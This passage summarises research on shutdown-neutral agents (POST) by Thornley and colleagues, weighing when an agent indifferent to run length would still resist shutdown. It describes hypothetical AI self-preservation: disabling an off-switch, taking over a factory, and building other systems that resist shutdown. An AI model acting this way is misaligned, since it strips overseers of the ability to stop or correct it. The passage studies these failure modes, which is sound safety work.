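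Cullen and colleagues accept that their score doesn't measure usefulness in the everyday sense. They define it this way because an agent that always chose the longer run would prefer longer runs, and might resist shutdown to get them. In most jobs, people can decide how long the agent runs, so it may lose little by having no preference about length. The loss is larger if the agent has to keep itself going. Suppose a delivery robot treats a flat battery as a shutdown. Charging takes a minute away from deliveries whatever the length of the run, so a neutral robot won't charge. The designers would have to define shutdown more narrowly, so that a robot with a flat battery still counts as running but can't deliver anything.

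Neutrality also protects people only when resisting shutdown leaves the agent worse off. In the paperclip example, an agent that resists makes one fewer paperclip at each length. A neutral agent would resist if it could do so by taking over a factory that produced more paperclips at every length. Thornley explicitly requires that for every way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good at each length and better at one. This condition is plausible when disabling the off-switch uses up the agent's time and resources, but less plausible when the same action also gives it more resources.

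A neutral agent might also build other systems that resist shutdown. It wouldn't give anything up to hide them just for the sake of running longer, so overseers would have a better chance of noticing them.

Thornley and colleagues expect POST to be easier to train than full alignment, because developers can measure exactly how long each run lasted but can't easily measure whether an agent did what people wanted. This is still a hypothesis, because the experiments compare the new reward with an ordinary one, not with training that aims directly at obedience, and nobody has shown that the behaviour survives in systems capable of resisting shutdown outside a test.
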